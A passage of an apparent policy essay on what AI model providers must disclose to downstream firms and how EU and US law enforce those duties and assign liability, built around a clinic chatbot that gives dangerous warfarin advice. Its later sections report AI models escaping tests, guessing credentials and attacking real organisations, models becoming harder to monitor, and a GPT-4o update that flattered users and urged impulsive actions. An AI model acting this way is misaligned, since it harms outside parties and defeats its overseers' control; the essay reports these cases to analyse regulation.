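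These protections are strong for the people who get them. But the provider publishes the criteria and chooses among the applicants, so the protections do not clearly cover an ordinary user, such as a pharmacist who notices a dangerous answer at work and spends the evening looking for more. That user still depends on the provider's terms of service and goodwill.

Public competitions partly solve the problem, because contestants have permission to attack. Kahn describes one that Gray Swan opened in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The public can attack only model versions with safeguards. In separate private contests, vetted testers who sign confidentiality agreements sometimes get versions without safeguards. A person has to supervise each agent under test, and Gray Swan watches for agents that leave the test environment. That precaution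 seems more reasonable since OpenAI's agents left theirs in July.

But sponsors decide which faults earn prizes, and contestants look for those. Kahn also reports that fewer people are now able and willing to do the work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. A provider that relies on volunteers may therefore find fewer who can keep up with its models.

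*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another group of colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. The shared system matters because the same attack often works on several models. A researcher who found a dangerous flaw in Kimi K2.5 might report it to Moonshot without knowing that Cursor had built a product on the same model, and Cursor's customers would benefit only if somebody passed the report on.

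## What providers must tell those who build on their models

Before the software firm in the clinic example sells its chatbot, it has to decide whether the provider's model is fit to answer patients. It needs to know what the model is good and bad at, which uses the provider intended or ruled out, and what kinds of text the model was trained on. It also needs the provider to share its test results and the model's known failures, and to warn it when a new version behaves differently.

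The public summary that the EU requires covers only the training data. The firm could learn from OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra that some of the text came from Common Crawl, but not how often the model gives dangerous advice about blood thinners. The AI Act therefore separately requires providers to inform downstream firms.

### The European duty to inform

Under Article 53(1)(b), a provider must keep documentation up to date and give it to firms that intend to build its model into an AI system. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the documentation must give these firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. It must also contain at least the items in Annex XII.

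According to the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, these items include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters. The provider must also describe the inputs and outputs, how to integrate the model, and the type, provenance and curation of the data. The list does not include test results or known failures. A provider that withheld serious known failures would probably breach the first requirement, but "good understanding" is vague and the duty is subject to trade secret protection. The Commission could add test results and known failures to the list without a new law, because Article 53 lets it amend the annex as technology develops.

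The duty also does not extend to the clinic, which only uses the finished chatbot and so has to rely on what the software firm passes on. A developer that turns one model into another and publishes the weights, without building a system, is not clearly owed the information either.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) adds detail for providers that sign its transparency chapter. Its Model Documentation Form marks who may receive each item.

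| Subject | Downstream firms receive | Only authorities can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, versions, release dates, any model it was modified from | Evidence of authenticity, such as a hash |
| Design | Outline of the architecture, limits on inputs and outputs, a size band | Exact number of parameters, reasons for the design |
| Use | Acceptable-use policy, intended or restricted uses, suitable kinds of system, technical requirements | Nothing further of substance |
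| Data | Types, broad categories of source, cleaning methods | Subject areas, how the provider obtained the data, amounts, checks for unsuitable sources and bias |
| Training | Nothing | Methods, duration, computing power, energy |

The division is hard to justify for some of the data fields. The software firm would learn that the provider had crawled the web and removed irrelevant content, but not whether healthcare was one of the main subjects in the data. Only authorities receive the description of the main subjects, although it would reveal very little to a competitor. The size band also appears to fall short of Annex XII, which lists the number of parameters.

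Providers should give downstream firms their part of the form without being asked, while authorities must request theirs and state a legal basis and purpose. A firm can also ask for more information if it needs this to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limits or to comply with the Act. The provider must answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, but may protect its trade secrets. This right to ask may be the most useful part of the chapter, because the form has no field for test results. The software firm could ask how many medication questions the provider tested the model on, which version it tested, and how many answers were dangerous.

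Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after they place the model on the market. If a patient's claim reached court several years after the stroke, the provider should still have the version that applied when the firm built the chatbot. The firm should keep its own copy, along with any answers it received.

A firm that gets no answer can now complain to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, covers alleged breaches of any of model providers' duties, including those on copyright and systemic risk. The complaint can be in any official EU language, and must explain why the firm qualifies as a downstream provider and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The Commission handles complaints confidentially but does not accept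 anonymous ones. A small firm may still hesitate, because a provider that ignored its requests could probably guess who complained.

Because of the open-source exemption, the developer of an open model below the systemic-risk threshold does not have to answer questions about it, although anyone can download and test the model.

### Building on a model with undisclosed data

A firm may know little about the model it started from, which limits what it can tell those who build on its own model. Bielik v3, a Polish model from the open-source project SpeakLeash, is a good example because its developers have published a fair amount about their own work.

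Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bielik 11B v3* how they built the model from Mistral 7B v0.2. They joined two copies of its 32 layers and removed some layers at the join, leaving 50 layers and about 11 billion parameters. (The paper gives the number removed from each copy as eight, but leaving 50 layers requires removing seven.) They then trained the enlarged model on 1.1 trillion tokens in 32 languages and fine-tuned the resulting base model into *Bielik-11B-v3.0-Instruct*, the version that answers questions.

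So "fine-tuned Mistral" is accurate but understates the change. The additional pre-training took about 7.3 × 10²² operations by the usual formula, more than twice the threshold the EU applies when a modifier does not know the original model's training compute.

SpeakLeash's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives only "Mistral 7B v0.2" under model dependencies, which properly answers the question on the form. The summary then lists public datasets such as Common Crawl and FineWeb-Edu, a licensed archive of articles from a Polish technology magazine, and pages from public bodies and online forums. This list covers only the data SpeakLeash added, though a hurried reader could take it for everything the model learned from. Mistral did not publish the training data for its own model, and need not publish a summary of it until August 2027.

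The next table shows what SpeakLeash could honestly tell a customer.

| Customer's question | Honest answer |
|---|---|
| What is the model based on? | Mistral 7B v0.2, enlarged and trained further |
| What did SpeakLeash train it on? | 1.1 trillion tokens, with Polish making up 54 per cent of documents, then 20 million instructions and dialogues |
| What did Mistral train the original on? | SpeakLeash does not know |
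| Did the training data exclude sites that opted out? | SpeakLeash's own data did, under its stated policy; it cannot answer for Mistral's |
| Is the model reliable for the customer's task? | Only as far as somebody has tested the finished Bielik model on it |

Fine-tuners can easily overstate the effect of an opt-out. SpeakLeash states that it removes a website's pages from the data for all subsequent models if the site later opts out. But if Mistral had already trained on those pages, the next Bielik could still have learned from them through the Mistral weights. A careful fine-tuner would therefore limit such statements to "the data we added".

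Even a developer's account of its own work can be unclear. The summary lists Bielik v2.3 as a source of synthetic data, while Ociepa and colleagues list v2.6. SpeakLeash may have used both, at different stages. The summary also gives May 2025 as the latest date of data collection, but elsewhere describes public datasets acquired up to November 2025. A customer who needs to know whether the training data includes a law passed that summer would have to ask SpeakLeash. According to the European Open Source AI Index, SpeakLeash released Bielik under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence, so it probably has no legal duty to reply.

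Sources disagree about whether Hugging Face built SmolLM3 from an earlier model. Blankvoort and colleagues wrote that Hugging Face had modified SmolLM3 from a previous model and had given no details of that model in the summary. But Hugging Face's *SmolLM3-3B Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists the model's dependencies as "None", and its *SmolLM3* announcement describes a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, with the exact data mixtures published. Hugging Face is probably right. If the researchers meant SmolLM3's own base version, that would be an earlier stage of the same model.

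SmolLM3 does depend on other models for some of its training data, which Hugging Face generated with two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. SmolLM3's summary names one as Qwen3-0.6B but links to Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which turns text into numbers and isn't designed to write text. This looks like a minor slip, but an automated search that relied on the link could miss SmolLM3 when looking for products affected by a fault in Qwen3-0.6B.

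A fine-tuner can partly make up for missing information by testing. It can run the same medication questions on the base model and its own version, and report both results. This would show whether fine-tuning made the answers better or worse, though not where a bad answer came from.

### Updates, retirements and regressions

A provider that serves its model through an API can change the model after the software firm has finished testing. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of its coding answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. A person could easily have removed the marks, but a product that ran the answers automatically would have stopped working.

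A change can also make a model less safe. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

OpenAI explained on 2 May that its standard test results had looked good and that trial users had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle ChatGPT updates and explain their known limitations.

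That account was fairly candid, but it came after the change. Until then, a developer whose product had changed in this way would have had no particular reason to repeat its tests. The statistical tests for altered endpoints can detect a change in a model's answers, but not whether it matters to patients.

Many providers let API customers choose a dated version that should stay the same. This protects the software firm until the provider retires that version. OpenAI announced on 14 April 2025 that it would switch off the GPT-4.5 preview in its API on 14 July, and Anthropic's policy that year was to give at least 60 days' notice. Two or three months may be enough to retest an appointments chatbot, but not to find another supplier if the replacement gives worse medical advice.

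The Code only partly deals with this problem. Signatories must update their documentation to reflect relevant changes and give downstream firms the latest version. But the transparency chapter does not require them to warn firms before a change or to list what has become better or worse. A useful notice would give the date of the change, the old and new version names, both versions' results on the same safety tests, and how long the old version will remain available.

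### What the contracts add

Contracts could fill some of these gaps, but large providers' standard terms mostly protect the provider. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms as they stood in 2025 with Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty that answers are accurate | No | No | No |
| Indemnity for copyright claims | Yes, with exclusions | Yes, with exclusions | No; the user indemnifies Meta for claims arising from its use |
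| Training other models on the outputs | Not to compete with OpenAI, with some exceptions | Not to compete with Anthropic | Yes, but a model made available to others must have a name starting with "Llama" |

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a legal claim. If a publisher sued the software firm because the model had reproduced an article, OpenAI or Anthropic might have to defend the firm and pay the damages. The indemnity does not cover a claim by a patient harmed by bad advice. It also excludes some claims that arise because the customer modified the service or combined it with something else, as downstream firms usually do.

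These indemnities still give customers some assurance without requiring the provider to disclose its training data, because the provider knows more than they do about the copyright risk in that data and accepts part of that risk. The provider makes no similar promise about medical accuracy.

The terms also impose duties on those who build on the models. In 2025 Anthropic required a qualified professional to review medical advice before it reached a member of the public, and OpenAI barred tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. A clinic chatbot that answered questions about warfarin with no clinician involved would probably have broken either company's rules. Such a rule could have prevented the patient's stroke if the software firm had followed it and told the clinic. But a general ban on unsupervised advice is a poor substitute for telling the firm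 which questions the model gets wrong.

Some of these contract terms come from regulation. Signatories to the Code's copyright chapter must prohibit copyright-infringing uses in their terms, or alert users to the prohibition if the model is open source. The bans on training rival models serve the provider's own interests, and a firm that has broken one has a reason to leave the teacher model out of its records.

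### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado has gone further than the EU in requiring developers to disclose known problems, but for a narrower set of products. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers of high-risk systems to give various documents to deployers, the firms that use those systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes the replacement, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026.

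The new law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a "consequential decision" about someone, in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a developer must give each deployer:

- the intended uses and any known harmful or inappropriate ones;
- the categories of training data, as far as it knows them;
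- the known limitations and risks, including when not to use the technology;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review;
- the information the deployer needs for its own notices to consumers.

The developer must also notify deployers of any update likely to materially affect the results or intended use, including changes to a model's parameters or default settings, within a reasonable time. Public release notes are enough only if the developer tells each deployer directly that they exist. The developer must keep version identifiers, changelogs and copies of these notices for at least three years.

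Suppose a firm builds a tool on a general-purpose model to rank job applicants and sells it to employers. If the firm knows that the tool ranks people with career breaks too low, it must tell the employers. It must also tell them if an update changes the rankings. It would not have to list the base model's data sources. What it says about the data need only go "as far as it knows", so it could have little to say if the model's provider had disclosed nothing about the data.

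The provider of the base model may have no duties under the law. The law covers companies that develop components for such decisions, but it exempts a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for that purpose and its acceptable-use policy forbids it. Providers can therefore avoid many of the duties by adopting such a policy and keeping their marketing consistent with it. This is reasonable for uses that a provider could not foresee, but the firm that built the ranking tool would still depend on voluntary disclosure or its contract for information about the model.

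The law would not help the clinic's patient much either. General advice before a dental extraction is probably not a consequential decision, and most health-care providers covered by US medical privacy law, along with their contractors for that work, are exempt from the main duties. They must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, but it need not name the model.

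The replacement also dropped some useful requirements. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the old law required developers to summarize their training data and to tell deployers and the attorney general about known discrimination risks within 90 days of discovering them. But the new law generally voids clauses in contracts between developers and deployers that make one party cover liability for the other's unlawful discrimination, so a developer usually cannot use its standard terms to pass liability for its own discrimination to an employer.

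The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may come later. LawFuel reported in June 2026 that a court order had suspended enforcement of both the old law and its replacement because of a challenge by xAI. The suspension lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI will file only once the state has finalised its rules. The attorney general has until 1 January to adopt those rules.

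### Detail that could help attackers

Providers can object that information shared with customers is hard to keep secret. If a provider sends a working attack to 1,000 firms, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 63 per cent. An attacker could also become a customer to obtain it.

This objection applies to attack prompts, but hardly to ordinary mistakes. If a model tells patients to stop taking warfarin, warning the software firm gives an attacker very little help and could save someone's life. Even for attacks, the provider can withhold the prompt and still tell customers which version is vulnerable and what to switch off.

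The usual reply to the objection is that providers can disclose sensitive details in confidence. The Code states that recipients of information from the Model Documentation Form must keep it confidential and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. That makes it safer for a provider to share such details, but it could also stop the software firm from warning the clinic. Providers should therefore write a plain account of the model's limits, separate from the confidential details, that the firm can pass to its customers.

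## Enforcement and liability

A provider that neglects its duties may have to pay a fine, compensation or both. A fine punishes the breach and goes to public funds, and the authority need not show that anyone was harmed. Compensation goes to an injured person, who normally has to prove that the defendant's product or conduct caused the injury. The clinic's patient would receive nothing from a European fine on the provider, but the provider might owe her compensation for the stroke even if it had met every duty in the AI Act.

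A missing record can matter for both enforcement and liability. If the provider never recorded where it got its training data, it has broken the AI Act even if the data was harmless. If a patient sues, the same gap may leave her unable to prove her case, or the provider unable to defend itself.

### The Commission's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, mainly through its AI Office. It can start by requesting the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55, and any other information needed to assess compliance, according to *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text.

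If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, it can also do this to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* page explains that the provider may have to give access through an API or hand over source code.

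According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can then request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal works well for a model that runs on the provider's own computers. Withdrawing an open-weight model can stop official downloads, but existing copies remain in use.

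Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and a startup with €10 million up to €15 million, which is more than its annual revenue. The European Commission's *Article 101* page requires fines to be proportionate and to take account of commitments under the Code of Practice. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the provider's side and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

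Providers can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. A provider with no training-data record therefore risks a fine if it invents one when the AI Office asks.

Separate rules cover finished AI systems. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the 2026 amendments gave the Commission exclusive supervision of systems built by the same company as the underlying model. These include ChatGPT but not the clinic's chatbot, whose builder did not make the underlying model. The draft procedure would generally give the Commission five years to fine operators of systems under its exclusive supervision, or up to ten if investigative steps restart the period. It does not govern fines on model providers under Article 101.

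### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office was very cooperative before August. In the requests, however, it expected providers to have used that time to work out whether their models were general-purpose or systemic-risk, and to draft the documentation.

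The European Commission has questioned some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. It asked how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

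The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said these developers had not published the training-data summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. The Commission did not send safety questions to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some, so not receiving safety questions is weak evidence that a provider was complying.

Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send a second one, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that too. The requests may be part of the reason the number of published summaries roughly doubled between early August and December.

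### Incidents during testing

The most difficult cases so far concern models that escaped from tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face. Anthropic said a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, adds a Google incident disclosed in September, in which a Gemini model accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. It guessed credentials that it treated as permitted by the test.

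OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews reporting in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen told the scientific panel in October that the first requests to advanced developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked the two companies further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes each company had made since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

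It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions.

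The Commission has given two accounts of its position. It told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main pre-training run. An unnamed official gave Euronews a narrower account, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

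The text of the Act is of limited help to the Commission with the second version. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which describes a planned trial better than an escape.

The Commission would have a stronger argument if the escaped model came from the same large pre-training run as one already on sale. Its guidelines would treat the two as versions of a single model, so the provider would already have had to assess and reduce that model's systemic risks.

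A failure to report an incident is easier to prove than a failure to contain a model. Soares writes that OpenAI's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report on the incident. The reporting duty already applied in May, although the AI Office could not yet enforce it. But if the exemption covers the test, OpenAI can argue that it had no duty to report what happened during the test.

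Even if the Act applies, some of its remedies fit these cases poorly. Withdrawing a model from the market does little if the provider has not released it. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab points out that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. Pandit suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as limits on a model's internet access until the provider fixes the problem.

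By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, or a fine on any provider under these rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal cases could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil-society groups call for the Commission to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. They also want the EU to build its own capacity to verify what providers report, because the most demanding duties rest largely on self-declarations.

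### The new Product Liability Directive

The patient would claim compensation under a different law. The EU's Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive that does not mention software. Under both, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

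The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and its recitals include AI systems. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The maker of a component is also liable if a defect in it makes the finished product defective. If the clinic is in the EU, the patient could therefore sue the software firm over the chatbot and the provider over the model. The clinic only used the product, so a claim against it would normally depend on national negligence or medical care law.

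Both companies might reply that she is complaining about bad information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The Court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product under the old directive. The chatbot case is different because the new directive covers software, and producing safe answers is part of what this software is for. Courts will still have to decide how to distinguish faulty software from bad information.

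Suppose the patient gets past this objection and the provider has good records. She produces the chat log and a neurologist's report that stopping warfarin probably led to the stroke. If the court finds her claim plausible, it can order both companies to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting their trade secrets.

The provider's records show that it asked the model 1,000 medication questions and got 40 dangerous answers. They also show that it told the software firm the result and warned the firm not to let the model advise patients without a clinician. The provider can argue that the model was as safe as its instructions suggested, and that the fault lay in the chatbot's design. The directive exempts a component maker if it proves that the finished product's design caused the defect. On these facts, the software firm would probably have to pay.

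Good records protect a provider only if it acted sensibly on what it learned. If the provider had found the same 40 answers but sent no warning, its records would help the patient's case instead.

Now suppose the provider never tested the model on medication questions and has no record of whether it trained on the forum. Under the directive, courts must presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. But the disclosure duty covers evidence "at its disposal", so the provider could argue that it has withheld nothing. On this reading, the presumption applies to a company that hides a bad test result but not to one that never ran the test. The recitals narrow this gap a little, because a defendant may have to create a new document by compiling evidence it already has. For example, the provider might have to search its old crawl logs for the forum's address.

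Another presumption could fill much of the gap. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely and faces excessive difficulties in proving them, especially because of technical complexity. To show that likelihood, her experts might ask the chatbot the same question 100 times and get the dangerous advice in 30 answers. The provider could try to rebut the presumption, but it would have no tests or data records to use.

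A third presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The AI Act's documentation duties are probably not requirements of this kind, because they concern information about the model, not the safety of its answers. They are still useful to claimants, because the threat of a fine gives a provider a reason to keep records that could be used against it.

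The directive is less useful for the victims of escaped models. It compensates people, not companies, so Hugging Face could not use it. A person might try to claim if a runaway agent destroyed their private data, but Gori notes that a manufacturer can argue that the product left its control against the manufacturer's will. A court would then have to decide whether it is enough that the provider did not want the escape, or whether to examine what the provider did to prevent it.

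### Enforcement in the United States

American law has no single authority like the AI Office to enforce these duties. The table compares four routes that a regulator or an injured person might use.

| Route | Who can bring a case | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2013, probably through California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general and some local prosecutors; people who lost money or property because of the breach | Civil penalties for prosecutors; court orders and refunds, but not damages, for private claimants |
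| SB 53 | For civil penalties, only California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Orders to stop unfair or deceptive conduct, and sometimes to delete a model |
| Negligence | The injured person | Compensation |

The penalties under SB 53 are small compared with the European ones. Even for a developer at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A large developer might decide it can afford a single penalty, though repeated violations and bad publicity would cost it more.

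An order to delete a model could be much more expensive. In 2021 an FTC settlement required Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete facial-recognition models built from users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms developed with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. Neither case involved a foundation model. The FTC might hesitate to demand the deletion of a model that cost $100 million to train if only a tiny part of the training data was unlawful, because the punishment would be severe.

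Good records could limit such an order. If a provider with ten models could show that it had used the data in only two, it would have a strong case for keeping the other eight. Without that evidence, the FTC would have to accept the provider's word or seek an order covering all ten.

The summer's incidents have also led to action in the United States. Bot Mutiny lists an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, which the agency confirmed in September 2026. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the breach of Hugging Face violated California's computer-crime law. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

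If the clinic were American, its patient could sue the provider for negligence. She would have to prove that the provider owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her stroke. Discovery would give her access to the provider's documents. American courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit, but they have no general presumption against a company that never created the evidence. She could instead argue that releasing the model without testing it on medication questions was itself careless.

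American law also distinguishes between products and information. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia after two readers relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. In a May 2025 ruling more helpful to the patient, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product-liability claims against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app over her son's death. The claims could concern the app's design but not the ideas it expressed. The patient would therefore do better to base a claim on missing safeguards than on the wording of one answer.

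Congress could override, or pre-empt, state AI laws, but it has struggled to agree to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and AB 2013 and SB 53 were still in force in early December 2026.

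Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The new Congress, which meets in January, therefore looks less likely to pre-empt state laws without imposing federal duties in exchange. The TRAIN Act and the bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner put forward in September 2026 will both lapse unless the current Congress passes them. Depending on its wording, a future law could replace the states' disclosure rules but leave negligence claims alone, or it could restrict both.

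### Strict or shared liability

A legislature could make the provider strictly liable for harm its model causes, so that a victim need not prove carelessness. Strict liability's main advantage is that it would encourage precautions a court cannot easily see. In a negligence case, a judge can ask whether the provider ran the usual tests, but can hardly tell whether its engineers read samples of the training data carefully or skimmed them. A provider that pays for all the harm has a reason to do this work well even if nobody checks.

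One objection to making the provider alone liable is that it would also pay for other firms' carelessness. Suppose a chatbot is likely to cause $1 million of harm. The provider could prevent $600,000 of this by spending $100,000 on retraining, and the software firm could prevent another $300,000 by spending $50,000 on a filter. Each precaution prevents more harm than it costs, but if only the provider is liable, the software firm saves nothing by installing the filter. A provider that serves the model through an API could require the filter in its contract and cut off customers who refuse, but a developer of open weights could hardly enforce that term.

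Shared liability can give both firms a reason to act. If each pays half the damages, retraining saves the provider $300,000 and the filter saves the software firm $150,000, so both precautions pay for themselves. But a firm's incentive weakens as its share shrinks. If retraining cost $400,000, a provider liable for half the damages would not do it to save $300,000, even though it would prevent $600,000 of harm. A software firm liable for a tenth of the damages would not install the $50,000 filter, because it would save only $30,000.

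A court can reduce this problem by basing each firm's share of liability on what that firm did, so that a firm that skips a worthwhile precaution pays for the result. This needs good evidence. The patient may also spend years in court while the firms blame each other, and one of them may go bankrupt before the case ends.

The EU's directive combines the two approaches. It makes the software firm and the provider each strictly liable for their own defective products, and if both are liable for the same damage, the patient can recover all of it from either. The firm that pays can seek a contribution from the other. A provider could therefore have to pay in full for harm that was mostly the software firm's fault, but only if its model was defective, and it is usually better able than the patient to pursue the software firm for the rest. This seems the best available arrangement, although it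 leaves the clinic's share to national law.

The directive's weakness is that companies can largely decide by contract which of them bears the final cost. They cannot exclude their liability to the patient, but a large provider could still use its standard terms to make the software firm reimburse it, which would remove much of the provider's incentive to make the model safer. A legislature could make such a term unenforceable if the provider knew about a dangerous fault and did not disclose it. The software firm would still have to prove what the provider knew, so the rule would work best alongside a duty to record test results.
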